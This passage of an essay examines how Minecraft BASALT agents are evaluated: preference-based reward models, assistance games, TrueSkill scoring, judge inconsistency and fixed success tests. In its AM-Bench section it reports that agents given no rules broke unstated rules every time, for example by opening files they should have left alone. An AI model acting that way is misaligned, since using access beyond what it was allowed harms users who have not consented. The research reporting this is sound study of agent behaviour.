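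Comparisons don't show whether an attempt meets the goal. The formula predicts judges' choices only from the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of its predictions. Judges can prefer one of two failed attempts, and the model will learn that preference without learning that both attempts failed. Someone who wants to know whether an agent has made a waterfall has to ask the judges separately or choose a cut-off score.

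Nor can any set of scores fit preferences that run in circles, such as grand over delicate, delicate over wide, and wide over grand.

NotYourRL's reward model predicted over 80% of its rule-made labels without improving the agent, so high accuracy does not guarantee a useful reward model. Suppose a third of the pairs compared a human clip with one of the agent's, a third compared the agent with a random player, and a third compared a later clip with an earlier one. A network that could recognise who was playing, and guessed on the remaining third, would be right 83% of the time. The team's actual mix may have been different.

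To improve, the agent needed to know which of its own attempts were better. A model can be excellent at distinguishing people from agents and still score an agent that pours its water over a ledge nearly the same as one that pours it on the grass. The rule about later clips doesn't help much, since it favours the end of an attempt even if the agent has built nothing. NotYourRL's result therefore shows that accuracy on easy pairs is not enough. The team didn't collect human comparisons, so the result isn't evidence that they would have failed.

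None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it. In 2022 KAIROS dropped its winning approach and tried the method the organisers had hoped to see. People compared videos of the agent during training, so the reward model kept receiving examples of the agent's current behaviour. The agent learned from both this reward and the recordings, with penalties for straying too far from the recordings or changing too quickly. KAIROS won a research prize but finished well behind the leaders, and on the waterfall its agent did slightly worse than the organisers' cloned starter agent.

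Another team, KABasalt, also tried to learn a reward from preferences, and spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing training software. Both teams had only a few months. Their results show that scripts were the quicker way to win a contest, but show less about what comparisons can convey given more time.

### Agents that stay uncertain about the goal

A person usually provides recordings and comparisons before the agent starts the task. A BASALT agent that was unsure what the judges would like had no way to find out during its attempt. In an assistance game, the agent can learn what the person wants while it works.

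An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same world and share a reward function. The reward depends on θ, a description of the goal that only the human knows at the start. If the human's policy is π_H and the assistant's is π_R, both want to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are their actions at step t. The assistant gains nothing by merely appearing helpful, because its reward depends on θ and not on the human's opinion of it. It does gain by learning more about θ, and it can do so by watching what the human does or by asking.

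Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants a grand waterfall and a 40% chance that they want a delicate one. The right kind is worth 10 points and the wrong kind 2. If the assistant builds a grand waterfall without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. A clear answer would guarantee 10 points, a gain of 3.2, so the assistant should ask as long as the question causes the user less than 3.2 points' worth of trouble. If it were 95% sure, asking would gain only 0.4 points.

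*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model assistants, with the user's goal written in ordinary language. The goal reward arrives only when the episode ends. Either the user or the assistant can end it, whereas people watching a BASALT agent could not.

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, in which a person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and an assistant tries to help without knowing what the house should look like. The game has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block has probability p of being correct, its expected reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should place the block only when p is above one half.

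A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the human about 65 of 245 actions.

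It also helped real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 4.0 to an expert human assistant and 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate that expert. Its responses to corrections impressed participants. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

This is good evidence that an agent can work out a complicated goal by watching. However, each participant saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so the goal was exact and the house was complete when every block matched. Someone who asks for a beautiful waterfall has no blueprint, and may not know what they want until they see it. The theory assumes that the human knows θ, so it covers communicating a goal but not forming one.

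The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it will draw the wrong conclusions from what they do. Laidlaw and colleagues based their model on 18 recordings of five people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that finding the best strategy is generally intractable, but identify a class of games where it isn't. In these games, when several first actions would serve the task equally well, the person deliberately chooses one that reveals the goal. For instance, someone building a tower might start with the one block that no other plan needs. This requires the person to act like a teacher and the agent to expect this.

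### How often language-model agents ask

The BASALT organisers suggested that an assistant could learn when to ask by copying people, but people may be poor models for this. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another what to build. The builders seldom asked about ambiguous wording and mostly guessed, even though this sometimes caused trouble later. Language models given the same conversations sometimes did ask.

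Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models from 2025 and earlier questions with several possible meanings. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. When asked just to answer the questions, they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that people find useful and so discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

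Newer agents ask more, but it depends on what is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred either the goal, the background information or the rules. In one task, a precise request for a line count became a request for a suitable summary, which is vague in much the same way as "beautiful". They tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in 20,160 runs:

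| Instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Task completed | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Rules ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents were more likely to ask when they had no goal than when they had a vague one, presumably because a vague goal still gives them something to do. When rules were missing, they hardly ever asked about them. They finished as many tasks as before but broke an unstated rule every time, for example by opening files they should have left alone. An agent building a house might dig up the village path in the same way. A careful person might have asked before opening a private file, though it is a little harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule it was never given.

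Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so some agents left tasks unfinished because they were sensibly waiting for a reply. Huang and colleagues estimated that giving the full instructions to every agent that asked would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Agents also asked more often with one of the four frameworks (the software around the model), in 26.6% of the underspecified runs compared with about 10% with the others.

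A polished result can hide the fact that an agent guessed. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from requests to three agents that search for sources and write research reports. The resulting reports cited sources as accurately as before but covered less of what the user had wanted to know. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with stated assumptions often lost more quality than the others, perhaps because agents noticed only the more serious gaps.

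Answers to good questions can greatly improve an agent's work. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction with a user improved performance on vague programming tasks by up to 74%. Anthropic found that in everyday use, its programming agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

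### Learning to ask well

An agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores programming agents in a way that penalises both silence and pestering:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the agent's questions that are useful, and R is the share of the missing facts that it asks about. Suppose a task has four missing facts. An agent that finds them all by asking 20 questions scores 0.33, and one that asks a single good question scores 0.4. An agent that asks five questions, four of them useful, scores 0.89. A mid-sized model trained on a version of this score asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in a field it had not been trained on.

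*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to focus on relevant questions that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's results on vague programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, treat deciding when to ask and choosing what to ask as separate skills. They reward a question by how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a second model gives to the correct answer. If the reply raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1.

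This reward requires a correct answer, and nobody has one for the waterfall. A trainer could use the person's opinion of the finished picture instead, but a person, or a model of one, would have to judge every attempt.

The agent could ask the user questions that have short answers, such as whether a one-block drop counts, whether it may widen a natural waterfall, or whether it should remove its scaffolding. Asking "How beautiful should it be?" would not help, and an answer like "grand" or "delicate" would only replace one aesthetic word with another. The agent might do better to pour its water over two ledges in turn, scooping it up in between, and show the user both views. The user can choose between them without first deciding what makes a waterfall beautiful.

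## Having people compare the results

The BASALT organisers scored agents by the same basic method, showing people two attempts at a task and asking which was better. The final score also depended on who the judges were, what the organisers told them and how a program turned their answers into numbers.

### From two videos to a verdict

The organisers ran every agent in a set of test worlds and recorded the attempts. For each comparison, they chose two agents and one world seed, so that both agents started on the same mountain and neither could win just because its mountain overlooked a prettier valley. They chose the pairs they expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings.

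In 2021 the judges were a small group of hired contractors, eight of whom Shah and colleagues name. In 2022 the organisers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They hired only workers who had completed at least 10,000 jobs, had at least 99% of their work accepted, and passed a quiz about Minecraft. The quiz covered knowledge of the game, such as which creatures can hurt a player, and did not test how well workers could judge scenery.

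Each judge in 2022 worked through a web page:

1. Read the task description and, if they wished, look at examples of good attempts.
2. Watch the two videos.
3. Answer specific questions about what each player did and which did better in certain respects.
4. Say which player was better overall, with a draw allowed.
5. Justify that choice in at least 100 characters.

Only the overall choice affected the ratings. The organisers read the justifications to catch careless work and threw out 417 answers for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 comparisons by 65 people, including 682 of waterfalls. Milani and colleagues consider the answers well distributed among the judges, since nobody gave more than about 10% of them. However, around ten people gave over 100 answers each, together making up at least a third of the total.

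The organisers paid $3.75 per comparison, expecting each to take 15 minutes. Judges needed only about five minutes, so they earned nearly $44 an hour instead of the intended $15. According to Milani and colleagues, the evaluation cost $14,849 in total, or about $870 for each of the 17 players rated. For the first contest, Shah and colleagues had estimated about $100 per submission, and even at that price they planned to pay for judging only once, after entries closed.

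Judges spent an average of 296 seconds on each waterfall comparison, slightly less than the five-minute length of one full attempt. Many attempts were shorter, but a judge with two full-length videos probably played them at the same time or skipped ahead. A judge who skipped ahead could miss the moment when the agent poured the water.

### What the waterfall form guards against

The judges answered the first two questions below separately for each player. For the others, they could choose the left player, the right player, a draw or "not applicable".

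| Question | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Did the player create a waterfall? | Giving credit for a fine view to an agent that built nothing |
| Did the video end with the player looking at a waterfall it had made? | An agent that films a natural waterfall, or builds its own and then films bare rock |
| Who moved more efficiently? | Wandering about or getting stuck |
| Who chose the better location? | Pouring water over the nearest ledge, however dull |
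| Who took the better picture? | Building a good waterfall and framing it badly |
| Who seemed more human-like? | Confusing lifelike movement with success at the task |

The purposes in the right-hand column are inferences, since the form gives only the questions. The second question would have caught the organisers' 2021 starter agent, which tended to walk up to natural waterfalls.

Judges also had to mark the location question as a draw if neither player had created a waterfall, and the picture question as a draw if neither had photographed one of its own. An agent therefore couldn't win on these questions by walking to a good viewpoint. There was no such rule for the judges' overall choice.

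Milani and colleagues reproduce the form that judges saw in 2022, and it seems to contain a mistake. It includes the 2021 rule that the player can take a picture by throwing a snowball. Agents in 2022 had no snowball and pressed Escape instead.

A judge who took the form literally would have waited for a snowball and, not seeing one, might have concluded that neither player took a picture. This probably did little harm, because the second question asks only what the player was looking at when the video ended, which works equally well for an attempt that ends with Escape. Any confusion would also have affected both players in a pair, though it might have produced some extra draws on the picture question. The organisers published the judges' written reasons, so anyone could search them for complaints about missing snowballs.

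### How TrueSkill turns verdicts into ratings

The organisers fed the overall choices into TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed to match Xbox players of similar ability. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), which uses TrueSkill to rank language models, explains that it represents a player's skill as a probability distribution instead of a single score. Let m be the estimate of an agent's skill and s the uncertainty in it. A new agent normally starts with m = 25 and s = 8.3.

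Even a skilled agent has bad days, so TrueSkill assumes that its performance in any one match varies around its skill with a standard deviation of β, which is about 4.2 in the standard settings. If two performances differ by less than a margin ε, the match is a draw. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B − ε) / √(2β² + s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

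*GROOT* (2023), which describes another Minecraft agent, reports that human players had a rating of 34.2 with an uncertainty of 1.0 on the paper's own tasks, and the agent had 29.1 with an uncertainty of 0.9. If ε is 2.3, about 30% of matches between equals would end in a draw, and the formula gives the human a 68% chance of winning and the agent 11%, with a 21% chance of a draw.

After each verdict, TrueSkill updates both agents' ratings with Bayes' rule. If one new agent beats another under the standard settings, the winner's rating rises to about 29.4, the loser's falls to about 20.6, and the uncertainty of each falls from 8.3 to 7.2. Surprising results change the ratings more than expected ones do, and the rating of an agent that has played many matches changes less than a newcomer's. The organisers preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the older system from chess, partly because Elo doesn't estimate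 how uncertain each rating is.

A draw between two new agents leaves both ratings at 25 but reduces their uncertainty. If two agents' ratings differ, a draw brings the ratings closer together, because TrueSkill treats it as evidence of similar skill. This may be wrong, since a strong agent and a weak one might draw because neither found a way up a particularly steep mountain.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on three collections of votes about language models, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems predicted later votes slightly better if they ignored draws, although for TrueSkill the average improvement was only 0.5%. Draws were 37% more likely when the question was very easy, and depended little on how close the two models' ratings were. In BASALT, the task was more often too hard for both agents. Tang and colleagues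 didn't find extra draws on hard questions, so their result supports caution about draws in general but doesn't show that joint failures distorted the BASALT ratings.

Milani and colleagues report that 80% of comparisons in the first competition, in 2021, were draws. In 2022 the rate was 28% for the cave, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% each for the animal pen and the house. The organisers welcomed the drop as a sign that the procedure worked, but noted that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers might explain it.

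The fall from 80% has other possible explanations, so it is poor evidence of how much the agents improved. The agents of 2022 were better, and the players that year included two skilled humans and an agent that pressed keys at random, who were easy to tell apart from the rest. Judges also had to write 100 characters of explanation, which may have made them look harder for a difference.

### Putting four tasks on one scale

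Each agent had a separate TrueSkill rating for each task, and the organisers had to combine the four. They first normalised the ratings:

x̂ = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's estimated skill on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those estimates across all players of that task. If the estimates average 25 with a σ of 4, an agent rated 31 scores (31 − 25)/4 = 1.5. An agent's final score is the average of its scores on the four tasks.

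The 2021 proposal was to divide by σ alone, but σ becomes tiny when all the agents are about equally good or bad, as they were at building houses in 2021. The published scores imply a σ of about 0.09 for that task, whereas the uncertainty in one agent's rating was typically about 0.7. A team called mina was 0.18 above the average and KAIROS 0.06 below it, a gap of 0.24 that could easily be luck. Dividing by 0.09 would have widened the gap to about 2.6, but the minimum divisor of 1 kept it at 0.24.

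It is possible to undo the minimum and recalculate the 2021 leaderboard from the scores that Shah and colleagues published:

| Team | Official score | Score after dividing by σ alone |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.65 |

KAIROS would have dropped from first place to fourth. The minimum also affected the cave and the animal pen, where σ was about 0.55 and 0.75, but it had by far the largest effect on the house.

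The minimum prevents noise from deciding the contest, but it also changes how much each task counts. Normalisation was supposed to stop any single task from dominating, yet in 2021 the house task hardly counted, and KAIROS won entirely because of its waterfall score of 2.81. Its other three scores added up to slightly less than zero. Setting the minimum at 1 was a judgement about which differences are too small to matter, and the organisers could have defended a somewhat different number.

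### The results of 2022

Two of the organisers played all four tasks themselves to provide a human standard. The scores below are from Milani and colleagues, with a selection of the entrants:

| Player | Waterfall | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| voggite | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| UniTeam | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' cloned agent | −0.23 | −0.32 |
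| Random agent | −1.29 | −1.35 |

GoUp came closest to the humans on the waterfall task, where it scored 0.73 below the weaker human, who scored 0.48 below the stronger one. On the cave task, GoUp scored 1.63 below the weaker human (0.31 versus 1.94).

The answers to the specific questions help explain the gap. GoUp nearly matched the humans at making waterfalls but not at choosing sites or taking pictures, as one might expect from a scripted agent.

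The questions can also help a team decide what to fix. On the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at reaching areas where caves were likely but struggled to find the caves themselves, so Milani and colleagues suspected its cave detector. They could not have identified a particular part of the agent from an overall rating of 0.31.

These detailed results come from 394 comparisons among six players, or roughly 100 for each task. Six players form 15 pairs, so each pair has six or seven verdicts on the waterfall. No agent beat the humans on any question, and the sample is plenty to distinguish a person from random key presses, but it is too small to measure small differences between agents.

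### What a relative score leaves out

GoUp's score of 1.21 is relative to the other players' scores, so it doesn't show that GoUp made a waterfall. One agent would have come first even if they had all poured their water on flat grass. The form included a question about whether each player had created a waterfall, but the answers had no direct effect on the ratings.

The judges' written reasons don't fill this gap very well, because people can describe the better of two bad attempts in positive terms. Milani and colleagues used a program to classify the tone of each reason. It classified 74% of the reasons from comparisons involving GoUp as positive, but also 63% of those involving the random agent, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

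Scores from different years also aren't comparable. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall in 2021 and the stronger human scored 2.42 in 2022, but this doesn't mean that KAIROS built better waterfalls. The 2021 leaderboard had no human players to raise the average.

The 2022 scores imply that μ and σ were calculated with the two humans and the random agent included. Leaving the humans out would lower the mean and the spread and raise GoUp's waterfall score from 1.21 to roughly 2.5, even though its videos and the verdicts on them would be the same.

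The organisers have since published the videos and comparisons from 2022, so researchers can test a new agent against the same 17 players. They can therefore compare agents from different years, but the ratings still have no fixed meaning.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings to give meaning to the scores that comparisons produce. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they came from ratings (0.697). But the comparisons alone gave scores in arbitrary units, so Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points to place the others on the five-point scale.

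BASALT could use a few reference waterfalls in a similar way. The person who set the task could pick a video of a waterfall that was just good enough, and an agent that reliably beat it would meet the standard. That person would still have to decide what was good enough, but could do so by choosing an example instead of writing a description.

Relative scores can also be too noisy to rank the best agents reliably. Shah and colleagues thought that a second round of judging in 2021 might well have put the top three teams in a different order. If each task rating has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the average of four ratings has an uncertainty of up to 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has an uncertainty of up to 0.5. KAIROS beat Obsidian by 0.06, so on these figures there was only about a 55% chance that it was really the better agent.

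*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a similar weakness in the public rankings of language models, which are based on far more votes.

### When judges disagree by accident

If two judges choose different waterfalls, one of them may have chosen carelessly and would choose differently tomorrow, or the two may have different tastes. More judging helps correct for carelessness but doesn't resolve a difference in taste.

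The two are hard to separate in the BASALT data. The 17 players form 136 pairs, which makes 1,360 possible pairs of waterfall videos across the ten test worlds. The judges made only 682 comparisons, so at least 678 of these pairs were never compared, and most of the others were probably compared only once. Studies of other material give a better idea of how often people disagree with themselves.

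In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from an AI assistant and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose that each person has a settled preference and expresses it correctly with probability q, independently each time. They will repeat their choice if they are right both times or wrong both times:

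q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

This gives q = 0.8, so one verdict in five would be a mistake by the judge's own standards. If several judges shared the preference, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%. The sample is small and the material is text, so these figures are only a rough guide for judging waterfalls. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found broadly similar numbers for text and audio, where moderate consistency took three or four raters and good consistency took about nine.

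People also rate pictures inconsistently. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, asked 30 people to rate 45 photographs twice, more than two weeks apart. On average, a model trained on a person's ratings of other photographs came closer to their first ratings than their own second ratings did.

Removing bad raters won't eliminate inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent each rater was in a large set of judgements, and found a continuous range with no clear division between good and bad raters. The BASALT organisers discarded 417 poor answers, which removed the obvious cheats but not the ordinary inconsistency of people who were trying.

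Judges waver more when the two results are close in quality. *EZCAM* (2026) studied agents that take photographs, a task unusually close to the waterfall one. In it, 37 people compared 60 pairs of photographs. They called the two "similar" in 21% of cases and said they could not judge in another 7%. When they chose one, their choice matched the study's automatic score 79% of the time if the scores were between half a point and one point apart, and 93–97% of the time if the gap was larger. Verdicts on BASALT agents were probably more reliable when one player made a waterfall and the other didn't than when both made good ones.

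Some of the inconsistency in a judge's scores comes from the judge noticing things they missed before. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) examined how well AI-generated images depicted members of a community. One rater scored some of the images again after six months, and the two sets of scores agreed only moderately, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In several cases the rater had lowered a score after spotting a mistake, such as an implausible guide dog, so the second score was presumably better. A BASALT judge who overlooks that a waterfall was already there makes the same kind of error, and the form's factual questions should help prevent it.

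### When judges have different tastes

Researchers often measure shared taste by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists typical values of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. The value for a waterfall in a world made of blocks is probably between those for landscapes and artworks.

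A crowd can give very stable results even when its members often disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average correlation between two people's beauty ratings of the same images was 0.40. Yet when the researchers split the participants into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.976. A standard formula shows how this happens. If the typical correlation between two people is r, the reliability of an average over k people is

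R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.40, the reliability is 0.73 for 4 people, 0.86 for 9 and 0.98 for 60. A leaderboard could therefore produce the same ranking every time and still be poor at predicting which waterfall a particular person would like.

Some of this disagreement is predictable, so it can't all be noise. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of AI-generated images and trained a model to predict what each person would like. They tested it on pairs of images that divided opinion, where a single score for everyone could do no better than chance. The model picked the image the person preferred 61% of the time for people whose earlier ratings it had been trained on, and 55% of the time for new people.

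They also adjusted images to suit particular people and ran a blind comparison. Images adjusted to the viewer's own taste had an Elo rating of 1065, against 1038 for images adjusted to someone else's. This 27-point gap means viewers would prefer the images adjusted to their own taste about 54% of the time. Personal taste had a small effect in this test, although the effect might have been larger with a better model of each person.

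If somebody wants a waterfall for their own Minecraft world, 65 strangers can reliably tell them that a flooded hillside is worse than a clean fall from a cliff, but they are much less useful for choosing between a grand waterfall and a delicate one.

### Does it matter if the judges are biased?

The organisers' view that bias hardly matters in a contest where entrants aim to please the judges has some merit. If every team knew that all the judges overrated tall waterfalls, they could all build tall ones, and the contest would still be fair.

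However, the argument holds only if the teams can find out what the judges like. Shah and colleagues intended the teams to learn this from a public leaderboard, on which entrants and volunteers compared the submitted agents during the contest. In 2021 the leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and Shah and colleagues report that the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. Contractors, rather than these entrants and volunteers, decided the result, so the teams might have learned the wrong preferences even from a reliable leaderboard.

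Without good feedback, the teams had to guess what the judges would like, and people are bad at predicting each other's taste. In Abe and colleagues' study, participants saw 255 ratings by another person, along with notes from an interview with that person, and then predicted that person's ratings of new photographs. The participants made larger errors than any of the AI systems, and their predictions were biased towards their own ratings. A BASALT team that thought a side view was obviously best might likewise have assumed that the judges would agree. But predicting the average of many judges may be easier than predicting one person, so this evidence is only suggestive.

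Changing the judges can also change the bias. *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025) asked people which of two wireframe models of a building was closer to the correct one. The raters fell into two groups, one paying more attention to corners and the other to edges. Different models would win a contest depending on which group did more of the judging. BASALT replaced its whole pool of judges between 2021 and 2022, so a team that had learned the contractors' habits would have had to start again.

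Nobody can check how typical the 2022 judges were, because the organisers collected no information on their age or background. Age might matter, because when Maerten and colleagues used their model to adjust images for different age groups, the images for younger people had stronger colours.

For the 2021 and 2022 contests, the organisers' conclusion was probably still close to right, because most verdicts probably didn't come down to taste.

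Bias in the verdicts matters more if people reuse them. Milani and colleagues suggest training reward models on the published comparisons. An agent trained with such a model would learn to satisfy the tastes of 65 Mechanical Turk workers, especially the ten or so who gave the most answers.

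## Replacing judgement with a fixed test of success

In 2022 the BASALT organisers spent about $870 on judging each player, and the scores only ranked the players against one another. It is cheaper to use a fixed test, in which the tester sets a success condition in advance and applies it in the same way to every attempt. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* to evaluate Mirror, a Minecraft agent they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

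One paper calls the BASALT criteria "intentionally fuzzy" and uses objective ones instead, for fairness. In its version of the waterfall task, an agent succeeds if it places its water and the waterfall is in view in the last frame. In the cave task, an agent succeeds if it enters a cave or a ravine.

### How Mirror learns and when it stops

Mirror consists of two networks. The video planner takes what the agent has seen so far and generates a short video of what should happen next. The video-to-action model then outputs key presses and mouse movements that should reproduce the planned video. After the agent acts, the planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent ended up, so a mistake doesn't ruin the rest of the attempt.

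The researchers trained the planner on about 2,900 hours of people playing Minecraft, and then on the BASALT demonstrations of each task. It learned from the video alone, without the players' keypresses. Whatever Mirror has learned about good waterfalls and good places to stand comes from these videos.

The video-to-action model starts with no knowledge of the controls and learns them by playing. Training adjusts it to maximise

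log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where aₜ is the action the agent took at step t, o₁ to oₜ are the images it had seen by then, and oₜ₊₁ is the image that actually followed. Because the formula uses the actual image and not the planned one, failures are useful too. If the plan shows the agent walking forward and it jumps instead, the model learns which key makes it jump.

An agent that has never poured water has no example of pouring to learn from, so the researchers add random variation to its actions. If the agent is standing at a ledge and the planner keeps generating videos of water pouring out, a random key press will eventually empty the bucket and give the model an example. Mirror needed five hours of play (360,000 steps) and no reward function.

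Pressing Escape leaves no trace in a video, so the researchers trained the planner to predict a grey screen at the point where a player pressed the key. They end Mirror's attempt when the planner predicts a grey screen, which is in effect a prediction that a person would have stopped. They ignore the prediction if the agent has moved for less than one second, since it is probably a false alarm.

They also treat reaching the time limit as pressing Escape. Mirror can therefore pass without deciding it has finished, as long as its waterfall is on the screen when the five minutes run out. The players who stared at their finished waterfalls until time ran out would pass too.

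### Four waterfalls out of eleven

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, for a selection of the players:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained on recorded key presses | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (scripted actions) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
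| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The other learned agents in the comparison, including four that follow written instructions, also scored zero on everything except the cave. No learned agent completed an animal pen or a house.

Ryu and colleagues write in their abstract that Mirror outperforms methods with "hand-engineered task knowledge" on BASALT, but it beat GoUp's scripts only on the cave task. The two agents tied on the waterfall, and GoUp did better on the other two tasks. The comparison also omits voggite, whose waterfalls the 2022 judges rated second to GoUp's. Voggite mostly copied people but had some hand-written rules, so it is uncertain whether every earlier agent of its kind would have scored zero.

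The agents started from the 11 test worlds of the 2022 contest, and their percentages are all consistent with one attempt per world. Mirror's 36% is then four waterfalls, and the version trained on key presses made five. If an agent succeeds four times in 11, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 11% to 69%. An agent with a true success rate of 24% would fail all 11 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests.

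The evidence that Mirror beats the other learned agents is stronger than these ranges suggest, because the eight others failed 88 times in total. If four successes were assigned at random among all 99 attempts, the chance of all four going to Mirror would be about 1 in 11,000. The data can't show which version of Mirror is better, or whether Mirror is better than GoUp.

### What the waterfall test leaves out

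The test does not check whether a waterfall is "beautiful" or "scenic", and it gives odd results for the awkward waterfalls described earlier. A one-block trickle would probably pass, and so would a bucket poured beside a natural waterfall. A fine waterfall passes whether it is in the middle of the picture or only its left edge is in the frame. An agent that dug a channel and sent a stream over a cliff would fail because it never placed any water, even if the result was beautiful.

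The test fails agents that make a waterfall but don't photograph it. The judges in 2022 found that GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to that of humans, whereas Ryu and colleagues score it at 36%. They observed that its script could place the water but then froze once the agent was underwater. A single pass mark combines making the waterfall with photographing it, so a reader who saw only the 36% might conclude that GoUp usually failed to make one.

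Both human players passed the waterfall test every time, so the test can't reflect that judges had rated one clearly above the other. It also can't distinguish among the agents that scored zero.

The house results show a larger discrepancy. GoUp scored 91% and the humans 100%, a difference of one house in 11. In the judges' ratings, GoUp's 1.11 was less than half of either human's score. Ryu and colleagues took GoUp's attempts from the published recordings of the 2022 contest, so the agent had not changed, and the discrepancy must come mostly from the standard each group applied.

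GoUp built its houses with what Milani and colleagues describe as "hard-coded macro actions", which were fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. Before building, it looked for flat ground and levelled it further if necessary. Such routines can reliably produce something with walls and a door, but matching the style of a particular village is harder.

Ryu and colleagues define success only for the cave and the waterfall, so it isn't clear what the 91% measures. They don't specify whether a house had to match the village, leave the village unharmed or include a tour at the end. GoUp's 18% on the animal pen is unclear for the same reason.

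The ratings may also exaggerate the difference. TrueSkill measures how consistently judges prefer one player, so a human whose houses are always slightly nicer can score far higher. GoUp could be building decent houses and still trail by more than one point.

When Milani and colleagues turned BASALT into a permanent benchmark in 2023, they required human evaluators to do the final scoring. Ryu and colleagues used the benchmark's official worlds but not its human evaluators. They describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to those people build, which may well be true, but they didn't ask anyone to compare the two.

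### Choosing goals that a program can check

Other researchers avoid the difficulty by picking different goals. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, assembled about 3,100 Minecraft tasks and divided them almost equally into "programmatic" and "creative" ones. A programmatic task comes with a success function

f(s) = 1 if the task is complete in state s, and 0 otherwise

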